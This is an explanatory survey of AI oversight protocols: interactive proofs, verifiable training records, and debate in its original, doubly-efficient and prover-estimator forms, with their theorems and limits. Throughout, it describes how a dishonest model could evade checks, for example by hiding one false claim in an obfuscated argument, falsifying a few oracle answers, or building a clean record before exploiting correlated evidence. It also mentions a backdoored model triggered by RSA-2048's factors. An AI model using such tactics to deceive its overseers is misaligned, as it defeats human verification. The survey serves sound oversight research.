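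Chen and colleagues keep a single prover and restrict the computation or the oracle instead. Their protocols are *doubly efficient*, meaning that an honest prover needs only polynomial time and the verifier needs far less time and far fewer oracle queries than the full computation.

One restriction is *robustness*. A computation is ε-robust if changing up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers never changes the result. If ε is 1%, one of their protocols works as follows:

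1. The model performs the whole computation and lists all 10,000 questions and answers. It sends the verifier a hash of this list, a short fingerprint that commits it to the contents.
2. Using a standard cryptographic protocol, the model proves that it knows a list with this hash, and that the computation approves the contract when given the listed answers.
3. The verifier picks 200 entries at random. The model reveals them, and a person answers the same questions.
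4. The verifier accepts if all 200 answers match.

If more than 1% of the listed answers are wrong, the chance that 200 checks miss them all is at most 0.99^200, or about 13%. If 1% or fewer are wrong, the result is still correct because the computation is robust. With 1,000 checks, a false claim passes at most about one time in 23,000. The number of checks does not grow with the length of the contract. The guarantee assumes that the model cannot find two lists with the same hash. Chen and colleagues also give a version that is sound against a model with unlimited computing power, but the verifier must do more work.

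Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement, since people make mistakes and a conclusion that depends on a single answer is not very meaningful. But a contract of 10,000 passages fails this requirement if every passage has to be correct, because one bad clause changes the result. Checking 200 passages at random would find that clause only 2% of the time. Asking three people about each passage and taking the majority answer would help with honest mistakes, but the model could still hide the clause by falsifying two of the 30,000 answers. They leave open which tasks redundancy can make robust.

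They also require the oracle to be a polynomial of low degree over a large finite field (a number system with finitely many elements). Two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points, so checking a single random point almost always exposes a difference. The model encodes its questions in a polynomial G and the answers in a polynomial F, and commits to both. The verifier picks a random point u, gets G(u) and F(u) from the model, and asks the oracle whether F(u) is the right answer to G(u).

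For a computation with a million steps, an oracle of degree 100 and a field of 2^128 elements, a false answer passes this check with probability below 10^−30. The protocol also assumes that a certain lattice problem is hard, as some modern encryption does.

A standard method extends a database to a low-degree polynomial, but nobody knows how to do this for human judgment. People would also have to answer strange questions, because G(u) at a random point would almost never encode a meaningful one.

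### Proving how a model was trained

Cryptographic methods need less adaptation when the claim is about a computation. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) aims to let developers prove what data they used to train a model without anyone repeating the training. The attacker is a dishonest developer who wins by getting a false training record accepted. This developer controls the training code, data, memory and storage, but is limited to polynomial-time computation and cannot break standard hashes, signatures or commitments.

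The system works in four steps:

1. At each training step, it records fingerprints of the model's state before and after the update, along with a hash of the data used.
2. It signs each record and links it to the previous one, so that altering an old record breaks the chain.
3. It reruns a random sample of steps and compares the results with the records.
4. The verifier checks the finished chain and confirms that it ends in the released model.

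Rerunning a training step shows whether its record is true, so nobody has to judge whether the step was a good idea. Liu and Sharma prove that a true record always passes, and they bound the chance that a false one does. For example, if the system reruns 1% of steps and a rerun always exposes a false step, the chance that 500 false steps all go undetected is 0.99^500, which is below 1%, but a single false step goes undetected 99% of the time.

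On a model with two billion parameters, the system slowed training by at most 19% and used at most 11% more memory. In tests with 1% of steps rerun, it almost always detected data tampering at the levels earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model.

The proof relies on a cryptographically secure way to show that the recording software ran correctly. The version that reaches these speeds instead uses a deliberately scrambled program on the developer's own machine, which requires the additional assumption that the developer cannot forge, extract or modify it.

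Such a record could show that test questions were absent from the training data. It could also help outsiders check that a developer had split copyrighted works between two models, as the method of Vyas and colleagues requires. But the hashes match exact text, so a paraphrase of a test question would go unnoticed.

### Claims without a specification

A proof of what data a model saw does not show how the model will behave. To use a self-proving model to show that behaviour is safe, developers would need a function F that defines safe behaviour. The predicate φ in the security game leaves the same gap. The protocols of Chen and colleagues can replace part of F with human answers, but someone still has to specify how those answers combine into a verdict. Chen and colleagues also leave open whether any protocol can work without such a description. This question matters for scalable oversight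 because people may want to train AI systems on tasks they don't know how to do themselves.

A person could act as the verifier and question the model until convinced. *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes a 2025 analysis of this by Zhang and Sedoc, which assumes an "effective verifier" who can confirm valid answers and find errors before becoming too tired. This comes close to assuming soundness rather than proving it. *Trust but Verify* replaces the person with a language model and makes no formal claim of soundness, because such a verifier may miss flaws or reject good arguments when a question is near the limit of its ability.

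## Debate between two models and the arguments neither can refute

The single-prover protocols of Chen and colleagues work only if the computation is robust or the human judgment oracle has algebraic structure. Debate was an earlier proposal that needs neither, because a second model earns its reward by exposing the first one's mistakes. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, defined it as a game:

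1. Two models, Alice and Bob, see a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. A human judge reads the debate and picks the model that said the most useful true things.
4. One model's gain is the other's loss, and training teaches both to win.

Suppose two models, Alice and Bob, debate where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate can be short because it follows a single line of argument and leaves out everything the two models don't dispute. The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show where this is true.

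### How a weak judge can settle hard questions

To analyse the game, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time program H that outputs 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". If H answers questions alone, it can solve the problems in P. If Alice may supply a certificate x for H to check, it can solve those in NP. If Bob may then reply with an objection y, the answer is "yes" when

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

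meaning that Alice has some statement x that convinces H about the question q whatever Bob replies. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. Every problem in PSPACE can take this form, with a number of turns that grows polynomially with the length of the question. So for any such problem there is a polynomial-time judge that reaches the right verdict if both debaters play perfectly.

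Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting primes. There are six primes below 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but suppose Alice claims seven. Under the rules, she must split each disputed range in half and say how many primes each half contains. Bob then picks the half he disputes.

| Disputed range | Alice's claim | Alice's split | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 primes | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
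| 8–15 | 3 primes | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 primes | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 prime | 14 is not prime, 15 is | 15 |

The judge checks that Alice's numbers add up, then tests whether 15 is prime. It is 3 × 5, so Alice loses. When a total is wrong, the count for at least one half must also be wrong, so Bob always has something to dispute. If Alice had said six and given the correct count for each half at every split, Bob would have lost whichever halves he picked. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a debate about all numbers of up to 200 binary digits takes 200 rounds, and the judge still tests only one number.

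However, Bob has to know which half is false. For 200-digit binary numbers, the best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite takes about 2^100 steps to count the primes. The theorem holds regardless of the number of steps because it assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect real models to solve everything in PSPACE. They also warn that the debaters need to be about equally strong, since otherwise Alice might tell lies that Bob cannot refute.

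The experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used handwritten digits. The judge, a small neural network, saw only six pixels of each image and identified 59.4% of the digits when the pixels were random. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time if the dishonest one had to commit to a false digit in advance, and 74.4% of the time if it did not. The honest debater had an advantage, but the game involved no reasoning that a person would have to follow.

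### Arguments too large to check

OpenAI researchers tested debate on people in 2019, as Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup*. Two experts debated tricky physics questions, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. One argued for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. The team wanted non-expert judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

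The early debates didn't work reliably, even when capable judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, so the team made each round focus on one disputed claim. The dishonest debaters then exploited ambiguity by deciding later what an earlier statement had meant. In response, the team added *cross-examination*, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent taken from the moment the opponent made a statement. The copy doesn't know how the debate went on, so it cannot adjust its answer to fit. Human debaters cannot be copied, so a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered instead. In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have certificates that a program can check in exponential time. This result also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

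Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument in which a few steps were wrong but nobody could tell which. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

In formal logic, Alice can defend a false claim F by picking a statement A that seems about 50% likely to be true and asserting both "A" and "A implies F". Together these imply F. Since F is false, exactly one of them is false, but neither debater knows which. Alice can split each claim again, so that a true claim yields two true claims and a false one yields one true and one false. After ten rounds of splitting, she has 1,024 claims, exactly one of which is false, and Bob can say only that there is a mistake somewhere.

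The judge can't just reject such arguments, because an honest argument may also be long and fail if any step is wrong. A dishonest Bob can also claim that an honest argument has a mistake somewhere. A step checked at random will always be right in the honest argument and almost always right in the dishonest one. In two honest arguments that the team partly wrote out, the debaters' largest disagreement about any final claim was between about 100% and 96% confidence. Judges would often have needed to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater.

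As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, someone could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying. A reader asked whether other experts could find the flaws and was told that the team had not tested this systematically.

### A number with no factor in any interval

The problem is easiest to prove with prime numbers. Let N be the product of two large random primes. The Miller–Rabin test quickly shows that N is not prime, but it does not find the factors, and no publicly known method finds them efficiently on an ordinary computer.

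Alice claims that N is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and N into q intervals and claims that none contains a factor of N. Both debaters can run the Miller–Rabin test, which shows that N is composite, so both know that at least one of these claims is false. When Bob picks an interval, Alice divides it into q smaller ones and makes the same claim about each. If Bob guesses at every stage, he ends up at a single number that almost certainly isn't a factor, and the judge confirms that Alice was right about it. For a number the size of RSA-2048, Bob's chance of reaching a factor is about 1 in 10^616.

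We can write this as a reduction. If an efficient Bob could reliably pick an interval that contains a factor, he could factor N by repeating the choice on smaller and smaller intervals. So if factoring is hard, no efficient Bob can win this debate. The hardness assumption works against the overseer, as it did for the model that misbehaves when it sees the factors of RSA-2048.

Barnes and Christiano did not think this trick would defeat debate, because Bob could explain to the judge that factoring is hard and that his failure to find a false interval is therefore poor evidence that there isn't one. They were more worried about the physics arguments, which could not be recognized by their structure. They concluded that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, we can trust only conclusions in MA, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have a certificate that a fast program with random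 bits can check. MA is much closer to NP than to PSPACE, the class in the original theorem.

### Doubly-efficient debate

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024; first version 2023) prove a theorem for debaters with realistic limits. As in the single-prover protocols, "doubly efficient" means that the honest debater and the judge are both efficient. The dishonest debater may use any amount of computation.

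The task is now a program M with T steps, some of which ask the human judgment oracle a question. For example, M might be a plan for reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, in which one step is to discard studies with clear methodological flaws. Whether a flaw is clear is a question for people. The debaters predict what people would say, while the judge can ask them. If people's answers are fixed, the protocol is short:

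1. Alice writes out all T steps and the result.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step, asking a person at most one question. Alice wins if the step is right.

If Alice's result is false, at least one of her steps is wrong, and Bob can find it by running M himself and comparing. If all her steps are right, Bob has no error to point out. The honest debater needs time proportional to T log T, only slightly more than doing the task, and the number of human answers does not depend on T.

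In the earlier contract example, random checks would usually miss a single bad clause, but an honest Bob who can recognise the clause would point to it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues count this as a form of cross-examination because the judge can look up parts of Alice's transcript without reading it all. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) show that if a circuit of s logic gates can compute the answer, the judge needs to read at most log₂ s + 3 bits. For a million gates, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which gate Bob disputes, and three more to see the gate's output and its two inputs. The paper also proves that for every problem efficient debate can decide, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the input. But the debaters in this paper again have unlimited computing power.

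### When people disagree

Real people give different answers to the same question, so the main theorem treats each human answer as random. Alice now states a probability at each step, such as a 75% chance that a person would call a study flawed. The debaters then need a random number to decide which answer the computation uses, and neither should be able to influence that number.

Each debater chooses a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. The protocol adds the two numbers and drops any whole part, so 0.62 and 0.71 give 0.33. Because 0.33 is below 0.75, the computation continues as if a person had called the study flawed. If either number is uniformly random, so is the result, whatever the other debater does. Cross-examination keeps the choices separate, because each debater gets the opponent's number from an independent copy of that opponent.

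Bob can stop the debate at any step and challenge Alice's probability. The judge then asks many people that question and rejects Alice's claim if the share of "yes" answers is too far from her probability. If Bob never objects, the judge accepts the result of the computation.

Bob can't detect very small errors, which could add up over T steps. The theorem therefore requires M to be *K-Lipschitz*, meaning that if every probability in the oracle changes by at most δ, the probability that M answers "yes" changes by less than K × δ. Averages have a small K, while the XOR of many answers has a large one. Suppose 1,000 people each have a 0.1% chance of giving the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question. The expected share of "yes" answers changes by at most 0.1 percentage points, but the XOR of the answers may be wrong 43% of the time. The Lipschitz condition resembles the robustness that Chen and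 colleagues require.

By the theorem, if M is K-Lipschitz and gives the right answer at least two-thirds of the time, the honest debater wins with probability at least 3/5, whatever the opponent does. Running the debate about 130 times and taking the majority verdict raises this to 99%. In one debate, the honest debater's running time is proportional to K²T log T, and the number of human answers needed is proportional to K². Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked a slightly different version of this proof by computer.

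The number of human answers does not grow with T, but it is very large. With K = 1, the constants in the written protocol require about 20 million answers to the disputed question, because the judge has to detect an error of 1/600 in Alice's probability. For a task with a million steps, asking people about every step would take fewer answers. The theorem is therefore a result about scaling, and a practical protocol would need much smaller constants.

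### Which debater has the limit

In all these versions, the adversary is whichever debater argues for the false answer. The versions differ in how much computation each side may use.

| Version | Dishonest debater | Honest debater | What the theory supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate (2018) | Unlimited | Unlimited | Any problem in PSPACE |
| Debate with bounded models | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | Only conclusions in MA |
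| Doubly-efficient, fixed human answers | Unlimited | About T log T | Any task with T steps that people could check |
| Doubly-efficient, random human answers | Unlimited | About K²T log T | The same, if K is small |

In the XOR cipher, limiting the attacker made the theorem possible. Limiting the liar in debate achieves much less, because a liar needs almost no computation to divide the numbers up to N into intervals. The limit on the honest debater is the important one, since a protocol is useful only if an honest model can win with the computation it has. Doubly-efficient debate allows a liar with unlimited computation, so its theorem, like the one for the one-time pad, needs no hardness assumption.

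Doubly-efficient debate partly answers an objection from Chen and colleagues, who argue that debate unrealistically assumes two equally capable models, one of them truthful. The honest model can be much weaker than its opponent if it can still work through the task. But one model still has to argue for the truth, and the protocol relies on training to produce such a model.

### Writing out the whole argument

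The theorem requires Alice to write out the full argument in steps that people could check. If the model also has to find the solution, as when it designs the caffeine review itself, the theorem assumes the honest debater already has that solution and counts only the work of defending it. According to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), for a large software change Alice would have to document how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer every plausible criticism in advance.

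An argument that people can check may be far longer than the reasoning the model used. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) gives the example of a model that has learned quick rules of thumb from its training data. A checkable justification for its answers might be as long as the data. Barnes and Christiano noticed something similar in their experts, who could be justifiably confident of an answer but unable to write out, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could verify.

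Alice can save work by explaining only what Bob disputes. Suppose her reasoning has 10,000 steps, and each would take 10,000 steps to explain to a person. The full argument would have 100 million steps, but if Alice writes only her own 10,000 and then explains the one that Bob disputes, she writes 20,000. However, Bob may not know which step to dispute, because some may be claims that neither model can check. Alice can then hide one false claim among them, as she did with the intervals, which brings back the obfuscated arguments problem.

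*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers letting Bob test whether Alice can answer questions of the kind she relies on. In the factoring example, Bob could multiply two primes of his own and ask a fresh copy of Alice about the product. If the copy claims that an interval containing one of those primes has no factor, Bob can prove it wrong. But Bob must be able to create questions whose answers he knows and that Alice cannot tell apart from the real ones. He can't do this efficiently for some problems, such as a proof-of-work puzzle, in which the solver gets one string and has to find a second so that a cryptographic hash of the two meets a fixed target. Finding even one matching pair is hard, so Bob cannot easily make such a puzzle with a known answer. Alice's copy could also say that it doesn't know, which proves nothing unless the test question is known to be about as hard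 as the original. Prover-estimator debate, a later protocol, has Bob estimate how likely each of Alice's claims is to be true, so he no longer has to find the false one.

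## Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues published prover-estimator debate in June 2025. Alice, the *prover*, splits a claim into smaller ones. Bob, the *estimator*, estimates the probability that each is true, and Alice picks which one to debate next. She earns rewards by showing that Bob's probabilities are wrong, so a flaw that neither model can locate no longer helps her.

Three new co-authors found and fixed an error in the main theorem of the first version. The account below follows the July 2026 revision.

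### One debate from start to finish

The rules fix in advance the number of splits d, the number of subclaims q per split, and the factor ρ by which rewards grow each round.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. Alice earns a small initial reward, which averages 1/ρ^(d+1) times the probability Bob gave to her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into q subclaims.
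3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. Together these imply a new probability for the claim itself.
4. If the new probability differs from the old one in the direction Alice named, she gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses. The first such difference counts 1/ρ^d.
5. Alice picks a subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for it with rewards ρ times larger.
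6. After the last split, a human judges the subclaim that Alice picked, using evidence from a fresh copy of Alice that has not seen the debate. Alice names a direction once more, and gains or loses by how far Bob's probability was from the human's answer.

Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses.

Suppose four of five trials support a drug, and the question is whether most do. With one split and ρ = 2, the initial reward is at most 1/4, the first difference has weight 1/2, and the human's answer has weight 1. Alice truthfully answers yes. If Bob is honest, he assigns the claim a probability of 100%, and Alice receives a total reward of 0.25.

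Now suppose Bob lies and puts the claim at 20%. Alice earns only 0.05 at first, and says that 20% is too low. Bob then has two main options:

- He can tell the truth about the trials. His new figures imply that the claim is certain, so Alice gains 1/2 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.4.
- He can keep up the lie. To make the majority fail 80% of the time, he has to make at least two of the four supportive trials fail each time, so he must put at least one of them at 60% or lower. Alice picks that trial and says his figure is too low. The human confirms that the trial supports the drug, and Alice gains at least 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

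Either way Alice ends with at least 0.45 on average, so Bob loses at least 0.2 by lying. The same holds in longer debates. Bob can divide an error by at most ρ at each split by spreading it over the subclaims, but the rewards grow by a factor of ρ, so delaying the error doesn't reduce his loss.

### One flaw among ten subclaims

Suppose instead that Alice lies. She splits a false claim into ten subclaims that together would imply it. Nine are true and one is false, and neither model can tell which. Bob knows that the main claim is false, so he gives it a probability of 0%. He could know this, for example, from running the Miller–Rabin test on a number that Alice calls prime. In the older protocol, he would then have to pick the false subclaim, and he would fail nine times in ten.

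Here he can answer that exactly one of the ten is false and that each is equally likely to be the one. This puts every subclaim at 90% and still implies 0% for the whole, so Alice gains nothing from the comparison. (Ten independent subclaims at 90% would imply 35% for the whole, which is why Bob gives probabilities for combinations.)

Alice picks a subclaim. It is probably true, so Bob's figure is probably off by 1/q, or 10 percentage points. If Alice said "too low" and a human judged the subclaim now, she would gain 0.1 nine times in ten and lose 0.9 one time in ten, which averages to zero. Saying "too high" would also average to zero.

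If Alice splits the subclaim into ten more and hides any flaw in the same way, Bob spreads the remaining 10% chance of a flaw over the new subclaims and gives each a 99% chance of being true. His error on a true subclaim is then 1/q², or one percentage point for q = 10. Alice can profit only if she knows something about the flaw's location that Bob's probabilities don't reflect.

### Stability

Bob can use the same trick against an honest argument. Suppose all ten subclaims are true, the claim needs all of them, and ρ is still 2. Bob puts the claim at 0% and says that exactly one subclaim is false. These estimates are consistent, so Alice earns nothing until the human judges a subclaim, and then she earns only 0.1, compared with 0.25 if Bob were honest. After three such splits, she earns 0.001 instead of 0.0625.

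To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require honest arguments to be stable. A split is *ρ-stable* if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. This must hold for every ε, however the errors are correlated.

If m subclaims are true and the conclusion needs t of them, Bob can overturn the conclusion only by making m − t + 1 of them fail. His best strategy is to spread these failures evenly over all m subclaims, which gives ρ = m/(m − t + 1).

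| Argument | Smallest ρ for which it is stable |
|---|---|
| Five trials, four supportive, majority decides | 2 |
| 99 papers, 66 supportive, majority decides | 3.9 |
| Ten steps, all needed | 10 |
| 99 papers, 50 supportive, majority decides | 50 |

The error in the first version came from this definition, which limited the probability of each subclaim *given the earlier ones*. That probability can be far from the subclaim's unconditional probability. For example, if Bob says that exactly one of ten subclaims is false, he may give each a 90% probability of being true, but he must give the tenth a probability of 0% given that the first nine are true.

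Developers could set ρ to 10 to allow the ten-step argument, but the reward for honesty would shrink. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, training needs on the order of ρ^d debates to get a useful signal. With three splits, that is 8 debates when ρ is 2 and 1,000 when ρ is 10. Picking subclaims at random would also take about 1,000 debates to find a single flaw among the thousand final subclaims.

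### Why a good enough Bob exists

Bob's task was easy in the ten-subclaim example because he knew there was exactly one flaw. To cover every strategy that Alice might use, the soundness proof borrows an idea about forecasting that Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020). A forecaster p satisfies their definition for a set of tests if every test A in the set has

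|Pr[A(i, o*; p) = 1] − Pr[A(i, o; p) = 1]| ≤ ε.

Here i is a case, o* is its real outcome, and o is an outcome drawn at random with the forecaster's probability. A rain forecaster passes if no test in the set can distinguish the real weather from the toss of a coin weighted by the forecast. The definition resembles the one for a pseudorandom generator, with real outcomes in place of random strings. A forecaster can pass without knowing much. For example, one that gives each of the ten subclaims a probability of 90% passes every test that cannot locate the flaw.

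The proof fixes Alice's strategy and builds Bob in steps:

1. Start with a Bob who gives all 2^q combinations of answers the same probability.
2. Look for a test, built from a few calls to Alice's strategy, that tells the true answers from answers drawn using Bob's probabilities. It has to succeed by a margin of at least δ, averaged over questions.
3. If there is one, shift Bob's probabilities in the direction the test reveals, then look again.
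4. Stop when no such test remains. A standard theorem about gradient descent limits the number of shifts to a constant times 2^q/δ².

The finished Bob repeats these shifts on each new question, calling Alice's strategy as he goes. Alice's reward in any round can be computed with a few calls to her strategy, so it is one of the tests Bob passes. Her average gain per round after the initial reward is therefore below 2δ, whatever subclaims and directions she picks.

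The proof needs no hardness assumption, because Bob may use more computation than Alice. But nobody can run the procedure, since step 2 compares Bob's probabilities with the true answers. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but training would still have to find one.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe Bob's effort as comparable to Alice's. In their bound, Bob's size is at most a constant times q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η², where n is the length of the question and η is the extra reward Alice may still get by lying. With five subclaims per split, three splits, a ρ of 2, a question of 1,000 bits, and an η of one hundredth of the honest reward, the bound is about 4 × 10^15 steps even if the constant is 1, for an argument with only 125 subclaims at the bottom. Bob may need far fewer steps in practice, but the theorem guarantees only that his effort grows slowly with the size of the problem,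 and only if q stays fixed.

Bob must also have access to whatever Alice knows. When a reader asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't, Geoffrey Irving replied that the theory treats the two as the same model or similar ones. If Alice were a much stronger model, she could steer the debate in ways Bob could not counter.

### What the theorems guarantee

The main theorem has two parts:

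- **Completeness.** Suppose that, for all but a fraction γ of questions, Alice can correctly answer every subclaim her argument might raise, and that, again for all but a fraction γ, every split is ρ-stable. Then on all but 2γ of questions an honest Alice earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, even if Bob has unlimited computing power.
- **Soundness.** For every strategy of Alice's, some Bob within the size limit keeps her average reward at or below c/ρ^(d+1) + η, where c is the share of questions she answers correctly.

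Only completeness requires stability. If a true claim has no stable argument, Alice may lose the debate, but the lack of stability doesn't help her win with a false claim.

A second theorem concerns the strategies that training should reach. In a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, one player (the leader) commits to a strategy, and the other (the follower) sees it and plays a best response. The leader chooses the strategy that does best given that response. Alice has to lead because the proof constructs Bob's strategy from her finished one.

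By this theorem, Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly in every approximate equilibrium. The theorem requires that Alice can answer all but a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions, that her argument is stable on all but the same fraction, and that each player's reward is within ε/ρ^(d+1) of the best it can achieve. With an ε of 1%, a ρ of 2 and three splits, Alice is right more than 95% of the time, but the first two conditions may each fail on only one question in 1,600.

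The remaining 5% could include the questions that matter most, so the result suits a low-stakes setting better than one where a single error is catastrophic. Doubly-efficient debate has a stronger kind of guarantee, that the honest debater is likely to win on each question against any opponent. Li and colleagues have since designed a protocol that combines this kind of guarantee with stable arguments.

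For training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that he has always nearly caught up with her. They also say that developers could tell from Alice's average reward whether training had worked. But this test depends on Bob being well trained, since otherwise a lying Alice could also earn a high reward.

The first attempt to train models with prover-estimator debate failed. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) had Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters debate reading-comprehension questions, with larger language models in place of the human judge. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, its probabilities did not steadily improve, and training barely changed the prover. They conclude that the game's incentives do not reliably turn into something gradient-based training can learn, and that scale is not the only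 cause.

Their experiment is weak evidence for this. In the sample debate they print, the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. They updated the prover only once every five iterations, so it received about 24 updates in the largest model's 120-iteration run. They did not test obfuscated arguments. The estimator's failure is more informative, because they trained it on the judge's answer to each subclaim, which is more help than the protocol provides.

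### Evidence that fails together

An honest Alice needs a way to find stable arguments. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) describes a method, based on John von Neumann's work on error correction, of backing each bottom-level claim with many pieces of evidence and taking a majority vote. The original paper proved that this produces a stable argument if there is enough independent evidence. The 2026 revision omits this construction.

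Voting makes stability a question of safety rather than usefulness. It replaces "is this claim true?" with "does most of the evidence support it?" The soundness theorem then covers only the second question. The protocol does not check whether the evidence is independent, so if most of it is wrong for the same reason, Alice can win with a false conclusion and Bob has no error to point out.

*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* works out how much a shared blind spot matters. Suppose there are n votes, the error of each has variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation c. The variance of the average error is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n²:

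(nσ² + n(n − 1)cσ²)/n² = (σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)c).

For m independent votes it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)c),

which approaches 1/c as n grows. With a correlation of 0.01, a hundred votes are worth about 50 independent ones and a thousand are worth 91. No number of votes is ever worth more than 100.

Even 100 is too generous, because it describes the typical spread of the votes, while safety depends on the rare cases where most of them fail. Suppose each piece of evidence is wrong 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, a majority of 100 pieces is wrong less than once in 10^22 cases. If instead a blind spot makes every piece fail together in 0.11% of cases, with the other errors still independent and the overall error rate still 10%, the correlation is 0.01. The majority is then wrong at least 0.11% of the time, however much evidence Alice collects.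 A blind spot that affects only slightly more than half of the evidence can occur more often for the same correlation, and the majority can then be wrong in up to about 0.56% of cases.

A judge who checks single pieces of evidence sees the same 10% error rate with or without the blind spot. The difference appears only in pairs, where both pieces are wrong 1.09% of the time instead of 1%. Detecting it would take roughly 50,000 pairs with known answers. The note suggests estimating the correlation from many past debates, but says that a patient adversary could build up a clean record first.

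Human judges can also share a systematic bias. A reader asked Brown-Cohen and Irving what happens if people consistently rate claims with positive sentiment as more probable. Irving called this a big issue and explained that debate is a faster way to evaluate a large computation made of human judgments, so a systematic bias in those judgments could make the result unsafe even if the debate worked perfectly.

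### Barnes's objection

Beth Barnes, who had described the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, was impressed by the technical work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscation is a problem for this kind of oversight. She had always seen obfuscation as a problem of completeness. A judge can stay safe by ignoring every argument that might hide a flaw. It is harder to distinguish such arguments from honest ones that are also long and delicate, and prover-estimator debate rejects both. Barnes did not think the protocol solved the examples in the original post, and she noted that the definition of stability at the time excluded any proof in which every step has to be right.

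Irving agreed. He hoped for more experiments with human participants and for datasets built to expose obfuscated arguments, because most experiments since the original ones had been too small or too shallow to detect the problem.

Barnes's objection is right about the cases that worried her. But under the theorem, an honest Bob can compete with Alice without finding the flaw in her argument, and Alice does not have to write out the whole argument. The theorem's usefulness depends on how many true claims have stable arguments, which nobody knows.

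Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that important questions might divide neatly into two kinds. Models could prove mathematical claims in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and use debate only for conclusions that rest on a lot of noisy evidence. Barnes thought exceptions were easy to find, such as a model that has learned to translate a language without any parallel texts. The model might translate a sentence correctly but have no compact argument for its translation.

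Jacob Pfau proposed a test with questions such as "does this textbook use theorem Y to prove theorem X?", where only the debaters, not the judge, can see the proof. The debaters would have to argue from what makes a proof natural, and Pfau said it was unclear what independent evidence for that would look like.

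## Worst-case debate protocols and their proven limit

The guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds only on average over questions. In October 2026 Li and colleagues published a protocol that accepts the same stable arguments but whose guarantee holds for every question. They also proved that no protocol can do much better while the theory treats human judgment as a black box, meaning the only way to learn what a person would say is to ask.

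### A fragility check and a random draw

The rules fix in advance the number of splits d, a limit ρ on how fragile an argument may be, and a method for combining the answers to subclaims, such as a majority vote.

1. Alice answers the question.
2. She splits it into q subclaims and says whether each is true. If her answers don't produce her conclusion under the agreed rule, she loses.
3. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers. If the result is above ρ, she loses.
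4. Otherwise Bob draws one subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation. Alice has to defend her answer to it, and steps 2 to 4 repeat.
5. After the last split, a person judges the subclaim that Bob drew. Alice wins if the person agrees with her.

Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 papers, specifically 66, support a conclusion. If the conclusion is false, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her 66 claims about individual papers are false. Bob checks one of the 66 at random and finds a false claim with probability at least 17/66, or about 1/4. He doesn't need to know which papers are flawed, or even whether the conclusion is false.

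If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the conclusion, a single false answer could overturn it, and Bob might have only a 1 in 50 chance of drawing that answer. With ρ set to 4, her argument fails the check in step 3 even if all her answers are true. An honest Alice then needs an argument for the same conclusion that depends less on any single answer.

### Fractional block sensitivity

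The measure in step 3 comes from the study of how many questions an algorithm must ask to compute something. A *sensitive block* is a set of subclaims for which reversing all of Alice's answers would reverse the conclusion. In the first example, any 17 of the 66 supportive papers form one. Now give each subclaim i a weight tᵢ of zero or more, so that every sensitive block B has

Σ_{i∈B} tᵢ ≥ 1.

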